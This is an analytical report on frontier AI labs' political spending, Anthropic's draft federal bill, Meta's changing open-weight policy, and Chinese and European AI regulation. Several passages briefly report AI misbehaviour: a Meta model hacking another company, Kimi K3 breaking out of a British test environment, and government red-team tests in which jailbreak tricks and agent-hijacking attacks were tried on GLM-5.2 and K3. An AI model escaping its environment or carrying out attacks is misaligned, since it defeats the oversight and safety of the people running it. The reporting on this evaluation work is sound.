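| Leading the Future | $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; further millions from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | One national approach with lighter rules |
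| Meta's four committees | $65 million from Meta, which later took back $25 million | State politicians friendly to AI |

Anthropic's $40 million came in two equal donations, in February and July 2026. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the first to influence federal elections, but neither side disclosed this until Transformer asked about it for *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Journalists had widely assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements, and Transformer thinks this misunderstanding probably helped Public First look like a credible opponent without the money to match. The donation still helped Public First campaign, because the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns when Anthropic pays for its public education.

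Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a strategy borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry. Its advertisements were about immigration or the economy and often did not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group complained that his bill was part of a patchwork of state laws that would help China win the AI race (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

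Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost the June primary even though Public First spent $15 million for him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that his defeat angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI's staff, who had saved Altman's job in 2023, could evidently also restrain an executive, at least over his personal spending.

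Meta gave $45 million to a committee that works in several states and $20 million to one for California (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). It was worried about the growing number of state AI laws, and state races are cheap to influence (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). In July and August the committees refunded $25 million. A spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and would not explain them (The Daily Beast, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). Zuckerberg's stated views had not changed much, so the more likely reason is that AI money had become unpopular with voters. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending in the general election went to contested races.

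By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future's win rate was higher mainly because many of its candidates held safe seats. The group's money also did not reliably buy agreement. It spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

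### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* give the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Labs would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to report serious incidents.
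2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. Regulators could stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Every frontier lab would have to observe a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, lasting 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it.
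5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no numbers.

He also wants to limit *pre-emption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. He thinks federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey the federal law should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness (Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees with it).

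These principles would heavily restrict Anthropic, and the power to stop internal use would cover a lab's own research as well as its products. But six weeks earlier, Politico had obtained a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic's representatives were showing to members of Congress.

### The leaked draft

Anthropic's draft bill required labs to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire independent evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also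 have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Such rules make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz collects reactions from people who had read the draft. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, said it seemed designed to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe, while setting an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government. Commerce would have to show that no alternative would work, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. Bores pointed to Anthropic's June framework, in which the company said Congress should override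 state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He considered the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, than state law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered, though weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. His main criticisms were that it gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut models down in an emergency. He later added that the government would not license the evaluators. Since labs would choose and pay them, evaluators might compete to offer the least troublesome audit.

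Two California bills deal with the same problem. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also take complaints about their conduct. SB 813, as first introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would make a lenient audit even more valuable to a lab. Amodei rejects this kind of legal protection in his principles.

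In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the June ideas into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said any pre-emption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and promised to rewrite that part so that states kept more authority, including over standards for evaluators. He agreed that the threshold for stopping a model must not be so high that the power goes unused. He also said the draft already covered internal use and required labs to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems.

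Cimino defended the threshold by saying it came directly from California law. The numbers do match, but SB 53 uses the figure of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to help define the risks that labs must assess and disclose, while the draft used it to determine when a court could stop a model. The Hugging Face attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so under the draft a judge could have acted only on evidence that something much worse was imminent.

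Anthropic had a particular reason to fear strong federal powers. In June the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, months after the Pentagon punished it for refusing a contract term. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will. Bullock conceded that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit such powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. This distrust explains the draft's high bar for federal action rather well, but not why the draft also took power away from the states.

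### Conviction, a common rule or a burden on smaller firms?

Conviction explains some of Anthropic's conduct best. The company fought the ban on state laws even though this somewhat damaged its relations with the White House, and it wants to remain liable for harm even when it obeys the rules. But a lab acting on conviction alone probably would not have circulated a draft weaker than its own published framework. Cimino says it did so partly because newer ideas, such as pacing, were not yet ready to be written into law, and partly because some members of Congress have deep reservations about a bill that doesn't also limit regulation. By the time Amodei published his stricter principles, Democrats had won the midterms and were due to take control of Congress in January, so Anthropic may have raised its demands because it expected to get more.

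A lab might also want rules because they bind its rivals. In race models, a firm that would lose by slowing down alone can gain when a common rule slows everyone. This motive would fit Amodei's and Altman's appeals in 2026, whether or not either man cares about humanity. It fits OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 less well, since the bill would have bound its competitors too. Perhaps OpenAI thought it was far enough ahead to win an unrestricted race and changed its mind as Anthropic caught up.

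The regulatory capture objection is that the big labs want rules that only they can afford to follow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports this charge. Anthropic answers that rules should cover only companies developing the most powerful models and that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Its co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act partly because the fines might hurt smaller companies, which is some evidence against the charge.

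The charge is more plausible for companies just large enough for the rules to apply. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, Anthropic's June threshold, and about 0.02 percent for Anthropic at October's rate of sales. The burden would therefore be heaviest for a rising competitor just as it became a threat. Still, a company able to train frontier models already spends far more than that on computing power, so the rules would rarely keep it out.

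Critics of the leaked draft complained more that Anthropic wanted light rules for itself, with state laws pre-empted, than that it wanted heavy rules for others, which is the usual objection. Leading the Future's investors want much the same pre-emption, but with weaker federal rules in return. An industry can capture its regulator by weakening the rules as well as by making them expensive.

Two future developments would help separate these motives. One is an amendment that exempts every company except the three or four strongest labs. A lab that feared catastrophe could accept it as long as the law still covered every dangerous model, while a lab that wanted to burden smaller firms would look for reasons to object. The other is a change in the labs' ranking. Capability limits suit a leader that wants to freeze its advantage, and a general slowdown suits a lab that needs time to catch up.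 If a lab moved from one position to the other and still supported both policies, its support would be hard to explain by competitive advantage.

The most useful evidence may be the next draft bill that Anthropic gives to Congress. Amodei has said publicly that states should be free to go further and that new models should not immediately help build their successors. His lobbyists could include both proposals, as well as a requirement that labs not choose their own evaluators. If they again propose less in private than he does in public, it will be harder for them to explain the difference by saying that the ideas are too new or that Congress is reluctant.

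## Meta's open models under one unchanged leader

In 2024 Meta opposed California's SB 1047 partly because it thought the bill would endanger open models. By October 2026 it was charging for its best model and withholding the weights. Meta's market position had changed a great deal by then, but Mark Zuckerberg ran the company throughout and his doubts about catastrophe barely changed. If a leader's beliefs about danger decide whether a lab opens its models, Meta's policy should have stayed much the same.

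### Why two sceptics wanted open models

Zuckerberg's doubts about AI catastrophe predate Meta's language models. In July 2017 he said it was "pretty irresponsible" to promote doomsday scenarios about AI. In October 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails" and declined to estimate the chance of catastrophe, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't really plan, so they are a long way from human intelligence. He also thought a much smarter machine wouldn't want to take over, because the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. He expected engineers to make AI safe through gradual improvement, as they had with jet engines. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening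 humanity was "complete B.S."

Both men worried more about a few companies controlling AI, so they saw openness as a safety measure. In a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can "check bad actors with less compute" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He extended the idea in his August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He thinks the same holds for hacking, because defenders would use the same models to find and fix their own flaws.

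The argument works best where attack and defence gain about equally from a better tool. It is weaker for biological weapons, since an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would adjust Meta's strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". A lab that runs its models on its own computers can do that, but the change would come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Gan's race model, in which full openness slows the labs down, does not help him much either, because it concerns research findings and not finished models.

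### What Meta gained by giving models away

Zuckerberg also made a business case in the 2024 letter. He wrote that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue as it would for a company such as OpenAI. He recalled how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he didn't want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He had made a similar argument to investors on an earnings call in April 2023, saying that because Meta doesn't sell cloud computing, it does better if the industry standardises on its tools and improves them for free.

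Economists call two products *complements* when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. AI models are a complement to Meta's apps because cheaper models let people make more content, which gives users more to look at beside Meta's advertisements. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion a quarter and notes that this money pays for the computing power Zuckerberg describes in the 2026 essay.

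Free models also hurt companies that sell them. Doubters said in 2024 that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). That motive can't fully explain Meta's openness, because the company had been publishing its AI research and releasing models for about a decade, since well before ChatGPT put it behind. But giving away a model that was very expensive to train is different from publishing research, and Meta began doing it only when it was behind.

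In 2024, Zuckerberg's beliefs and Meta's interests both favoured openness, so that year's releases can't show which mattered more. Meta's later releases are better evidence of their relative influence.

| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers, until someone leaked them |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open, and free for most businesses |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Open |
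| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open; the model runs on one graphics card |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with limits on commercial use |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |

Even the open Llama licences served Meta's commercial interests. From Llama 2 onwards, any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission to use the models, a rule that affected few companies besides its largest rivals.

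### The first safety framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still committed to open models. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and listed outcomes to prevent in each area, such as a biological weapon with novel capabilities. If a model would significantly help someone bring about one of these outcomes, Meta had to reduce the risk before releasing the model. Meta had to stop development only if the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome and no safeguard could prevent that.

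*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the threshold for cyberattacks very high and the listed safeguards unpromising. The word "uniquely" is another weakness. Read literally, it means a lab behind its rivals is unlikely ever to have to stop, because some other model could probably already do the same harm.

The framework committed Meta, on paper, to keeping some models closed. Zuckerberg had made a similar promise on a podcast in April 2024, when he said he would stop releasing models openly if a qualitative change in their abilities made open release irresponsible. So his support for openness had a safety condition a year before Llama 4, which is evidence for the belief account. The main question is whether that condition had been met when Meta changed course.

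### Llama 4 and the retreat

Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025 and disappointed developers. Meta had used a specially tuned version to place high in a popular ranking, and the downloadable version did worse. By then the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released an open model that many developers preferred. Zuckerberg paid $14.3 billion for about half of the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab.

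On 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to be less open. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had changed much. He mentioned safety, but also said that some models were now too big for most people to run and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

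His stated reason for more caution was that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly. He may have sincerely changed his mind about how soon dangerous AI would arrive. But Meta's position had changed almost four months earlier, and its newest model had failed because it was too weak. No model Meta had finished came close to meeting the April 2024 condition.

The commercial motive was plainer by December. Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025) ("Meta's new AI model reportedly closed, with Zuckerberg in personal command; training tools include Qwen") repeats Bloomberg's report that Zuckerberg had turned the company towards models it could sell. Managers had told some staff to stop discussing open source in public while Meta decided whether open source was still worthwhile. Wang favoured closed models. LeCun, the company's best-known advocate of openness,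 had left, partly because he couldn't get enough resources. Before he left, Meta encouraged some staff to put him on stage less often because it no longer trusted him to keep to its message.

Meta reversed its policy on open models even though LeCun's beliefs hadn't changed. His departure can't have caused the reversal, since Zuckerberg had signalled it months earlier.

Wang's arrival complicates the experiment because Meta's top team changed a good deal in 2025, even though its chief executive did not. Wang's fear of losing control of AI may have contributed to Meta's decision to close its models. But Zuckerberg hired him to repair Meta's competitive position, so competition would still have been the initial cause.

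### Closing the best model, opening the second best

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights, then began selling developers access through the Meta Model API. That removed the main premise of the 2024 letter, because a company that sells access to its models loses revenue by giving them away.

Zuckerberg also changed his view of how much a lead is worth. In 2024 he argued that opening any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best ones, but in August 2026 he wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". This change of belief was about the market rather than the danger of AI.

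In the same essay he announced that Meta would open some models again. He gave as his reason that its new lab was now "up and running", and did not mention solving the previous year's safety concerns. Chan and Ortutay report that a Meta model had hacked another company only days earlier, so the timing was odd if danger had been the main reason Meta pulled back from open models.

The timing was better commercially. Chinese companies were leading in open models, and businesses had grown wary of large AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The Trump administration had told developers that month that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Muse Glimmer, the model Meta released with the essay, was in any case much smaller than the leading models.

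Muse Spark Open, which followed on 15 October, is a stronger test. It has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework. But Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report and encouraged developers to train the model further, which can remove the safeguards.

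Meta kept Muse Wonder, its most capable model, closed. NDTV Profit reports that Meta charges from 20 cents per million tokens, or up to $200 a month for a subscription. Investors had been questioning Meta's spending on AI, and KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* suggests that subscriptions could turn some of that spending into revenue.

OpenAI and Google follow much the same policy, selling their best models and giving away weaker ones. Meta's lab reportedly used OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma while training its closed model. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement but Zuckerberg did not, so their views on extinction can't easily explain why the three companies' policies converged.

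A cautious lab might adopt the same policy for a different reason. Releasing a model adds little danger once rivals offer something similar, and by then the model has usually lost much of its commercial value too. But if an outdated model could still help someone make a weapon, a lab that cared mainly about safety would keep it closed, while one that cared mainly about money would have no reason to.

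### Why Meta rose in the Safety Index

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index mostly because xAI's and Z.ai's scores fell. Both dropped well below 1.10, Meta's winter score, so Meta would have come fourth even if its own score had not changed.

Meta's score rose, perhaps partly because it had started to answer the survey. The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with describing the threats it plans for in more detail, and with paying outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the institute faults Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which undermine its reasonable whistleblowing policy.

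In April 2026 Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the catastrophes it covers. Zuckerberg rejects what he calls the "anthropomorphic vision" of an AI that will "just go do its own thing", so his fears probably didn't prompt that addition. Wang's fears are a more likely source, and so is the law, since the institute notes that five labs updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Reviewers used evidence up to 3 June. Meta's newest model was closed at that point, so the index doesn't show how they would have judged Meta's return to openness.

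### How much risk to tolerate

Commercial incentives explain when Meta opened and closed its models better than Zuckerberg's beliefs do. A defender of the belief account could accept this but argue that openness is the wrong measure, because Zuckerberg cares more about getting AI to as many people as possible, and a cheap closed model can do that as well as an open one. On this view, his attitude to danger may still determine how much risk Meta accepts, even if the company decides whether to release the weights based on revenue.

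Anthropic and Meta face similar uncertainty about harm but place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 when it couldn't rule out that its model was dangerous, whereas Zuckerberg proposes to wait for signs of harm before changing strategy. If Amodei had run Meta in 2024, he would have had the same advertising revenue and the same reasons to make models cheap, but he might well have refused to release weights that he could never recall.

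Their plans for AI that improves itself differ in the same way. Zuckerberg agrees with Amodei that such AI could let one system outgrow everyone else's, but he also writes that any lab that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. Amodei would make new models wait before they help to build their successors, while Zuckerberg would build so much computing power that most of it can serve people and the rest can keep Meta in the race, with several labs' systems checking one another. Zuckerberg doesn't think an AI that directs its own goals is harmful in itself, as long as people keep the balance of power, a view few leaders who feared losing control of AI would accept.

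ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, saying every lab can "move at the pace required to train its models safely". That view suited a company still catching up, but it also fits what he had been saying since 2017, when Meta was not in such a race.

Zuckerberg's conduct was closer to his rivals' than this suggests. He supports independent evaluators and says Meta's lab already uses them in several areas, according to Mathur. A month after warning that a policy delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, he disclosed that Meta had held back Muse for several months. He has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it was in nobody's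 interest, including his own, for him to decide alone. But he controls a majority of Meta's votes and can replace directors who disagree with him, so how much risk Meta tolerates still depends largely on him.

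## Chinese labs: conduct under state rules

Zuckerberg can largely decide how much risk Meta tolerates. The head of a Chinese lab has less choice, because the company can't offer a chatbot to the public until regulators accept it. If the law determines how labs behave, Chinese labs should be most careful where the law is strictest. Chinese law is strict about what a model may tell the public but contains almost nothing on catastrophic risk, so labs' conduct in the two areas can be compared.

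### From filing to launch

A lab that wants to launch a chatbot in China files details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing rules date from March 2022 and grew out of concern about how apps choose what people see.

Measures on generative AI added a second step in August 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that models that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. The lab must register the model and show that it upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects people's rights.

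A national standard turns these aims into tests for models. The current version, from April 2025, covers 31 risks. The 2024 version required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse but no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones, so a lab couldn't pass by making it refuse everything. The standard is officially voluntary, but according to the Future of Life Institute, regulators use it to judge whether a lab has met its legal duties, so labs have to follow it in practice.

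Since September 2025 providers must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to companions and other services that imitate a personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors or encourage emotional dependence, and must step in when a user seems suicidal. They must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules' own fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, so an order to close the service is a greater threat to a large company. Work assistants and research tools are exempt, so the rules don't cover most of the agents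 that worry people at the frontier labs.

In China, only voluntary state guidance deals directly with catastrophic risks from AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI and that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends regular testing.

| Measure | Force | Main harms |
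|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, 2022 | Binding | Opaque recommendation systems |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Forbidden content, discrimination, violations of rights |
| Content-test standard, 2025 | Voluntary on paper, expected in practice | 31 risks, mostly in what a model says |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Binding | Deception |
| Human-like services, 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence, self-harm, harm to children and the elderly |
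| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2025 | Guidance | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, social harms |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks |

The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among a model's possible dangers, but most of the detailed tests it calls for are about hacking.

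Chinese leaders take AI safety seriously. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and the national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators could build on this by requiring labs to test for catastrophic risks and publish safety frameworks. State testing has so far moved away from such risks. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, launched a benchmark in April 2024 that covered a model's desire for power, but that an update a year later reported only on hallucination. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which covers data leaks as well as hallucination.

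### What the labs do about catastrophe

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither version requires a lab to stop at a particular level of danger, which the Seoul commitments do require. Three Chinese companies, including Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published the safety framework it promised. Eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one, including five from outside China.

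Few Chinese labs publish what their tests find. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, surveyed thirteen developers and found that three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but kept the results private. The documents for its V4 model, like those for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, mention no tests for dangerous biological or hacking abilities. Z.ai did publish a hacking score for GLM-5, but as a measure of capability rather than danger.

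In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a safety framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development or release. Chinese labs that want a similar framework could use this one as a model instead of adapting Anthropic's.

Reviewers for the Safety Index found little evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai had a credible strategy for existential risk. They said that leaving the matter entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

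The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model that Z.ai released with open weights in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it never refused when testers asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model when it was working as an agent. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones.

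*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a joint test, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI published the assessment on 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights.

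### The state moves on hacking

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. It would also restrict the core technology of models with at least two trillion parameters trained on data the state considers important. A model could also fall under the controls if it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A lab might therefore make its model harder to export by making it safer, although the ministry promises automatic licences for some open-source exports.

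The labs responded within weeks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. The ministry can't penalize companies under a draft, but it had put one part into effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. The labs' response looks like unusually fast coercive isomorphism, in which organizations become more alike under pressure from an authority such as the state.

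But the draft may not have been the only cause. If the labs removed hacking material before training, they must have decided to do so before October. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing its weights in August, two months ahead of the draft. American labs had been restricting their best hacking models since April, and K3 had broken out of a British test environment. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm. He used to work at OpenAI and may have brought some of that concern from there.

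### Why labs under one regulator differ

The leaders' public remarks don't predict the differences between the labs well. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng put his name to a paper that calls AI agents untrustworthy, while Z.ai's Tang Jie has both warned about self-improving AI and made light of safety work on today's models. Yet DeepSeek scored 0.47 in the summer Safety Index and Z.ai scored 0.88. Z.ai was also the only Chinese company to answer the survey. These are only a few remarks, and either man may do or worry more than he says publicly.

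Company size doesn't explain the scores any better. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but their scores are almost the same. Z.ai's customers and investors could better explain its openness. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and sells its models through Amazon's cloud, so it has to reassure foreigners, unlike a company that sells mainly in China.

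Limited computing power may help explain why all the Chinese labs publish so little. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that American restrictions on advanced chips began in October 2022. To run safety tests, a lab with few chips has to divert some from training or from serving customers. But all these labs face the restrictions, so the shortage can't easily explain why Z.ai's safeguards are sturdier than DeepSeek's. It also can't easily explain why a lab would not write down who may stop a release, since that takes little computing power.

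Being behind is also a weaker excuse for Chinese labs than it used to be. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. Anthropic had added safeguards against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 seven months before GPT-5.2 came out. Chinese labs are therefore releasing models at a level of capability where at least some American labs had already decided they needed stronger safeguards.

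Open release is the explanation that best fits the weak safeguards, because a lab gains less from building safeguards that users can remove. Openness also brought Chinese labs users. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models that developers have built from Alibaba's Qwen. A lab that withheld weights for safety would risk that growth.

But most Chinese labs released their weights, so their differences show more clearly in how they responded to the October draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that Alibaba withheld its weights, while DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to keep releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Alibaba sells cloud computing and can earn money from a closed model, much as Meta hoped to with Muse Spark. Withholding the weights also avoids much of the new paperwork, because the export rules don't cover overseas customers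 who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The state put pressure on all these labs, but each lab's business influenced how it complied.

### Mistral under European law

Mistral, the French lab, came last in the Safety Index with 0.33, even though European law is much more specific about catastrophe than Chinese law. The European Union's code of practice covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should define levels of risk and plan safeguards for each. Mistral signed it, but by June 2026 the lab had not published a safety framework, and the documents for Mistral Large 3 mentioned no tests for dangerous biological or hacking abilities.

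A strict code is not enough on its own. Anthropic signed the same code as Mistral and ranked first, so the code can't explain the gap between them. Reviewers noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it, which makes Mistral one of the better cases for the view that leaders' beliefs matter. But Mistral also has weaker models and less money than the top three labs, which would probably lower its score under any leader.

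The comparison is unfair to the law in one respect, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Chinese regulators could already keep a chatbot off the market. That power lets them make a lab run 2,000 test questions, and the labs' reaction to the export draft suggests that they could make labs test for hacking too. If Mistral now publishes a full framework, the threat of fines will probably be the reason.

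### Duties that a scorecard can't see

A Chinese lab might object that Western scorecards give companies credit for publishing in English but not for what they tell the state. The Safety Index partly supports this objection. Its information sharing domain counts reports to a G7 process and signatures on the European code and the Seoul commitments. None of the domain's ten indicators is specifically about the Chinese commitments of December 2024, and a security assessment filed with China's internet regulator earns little credit in this domain.

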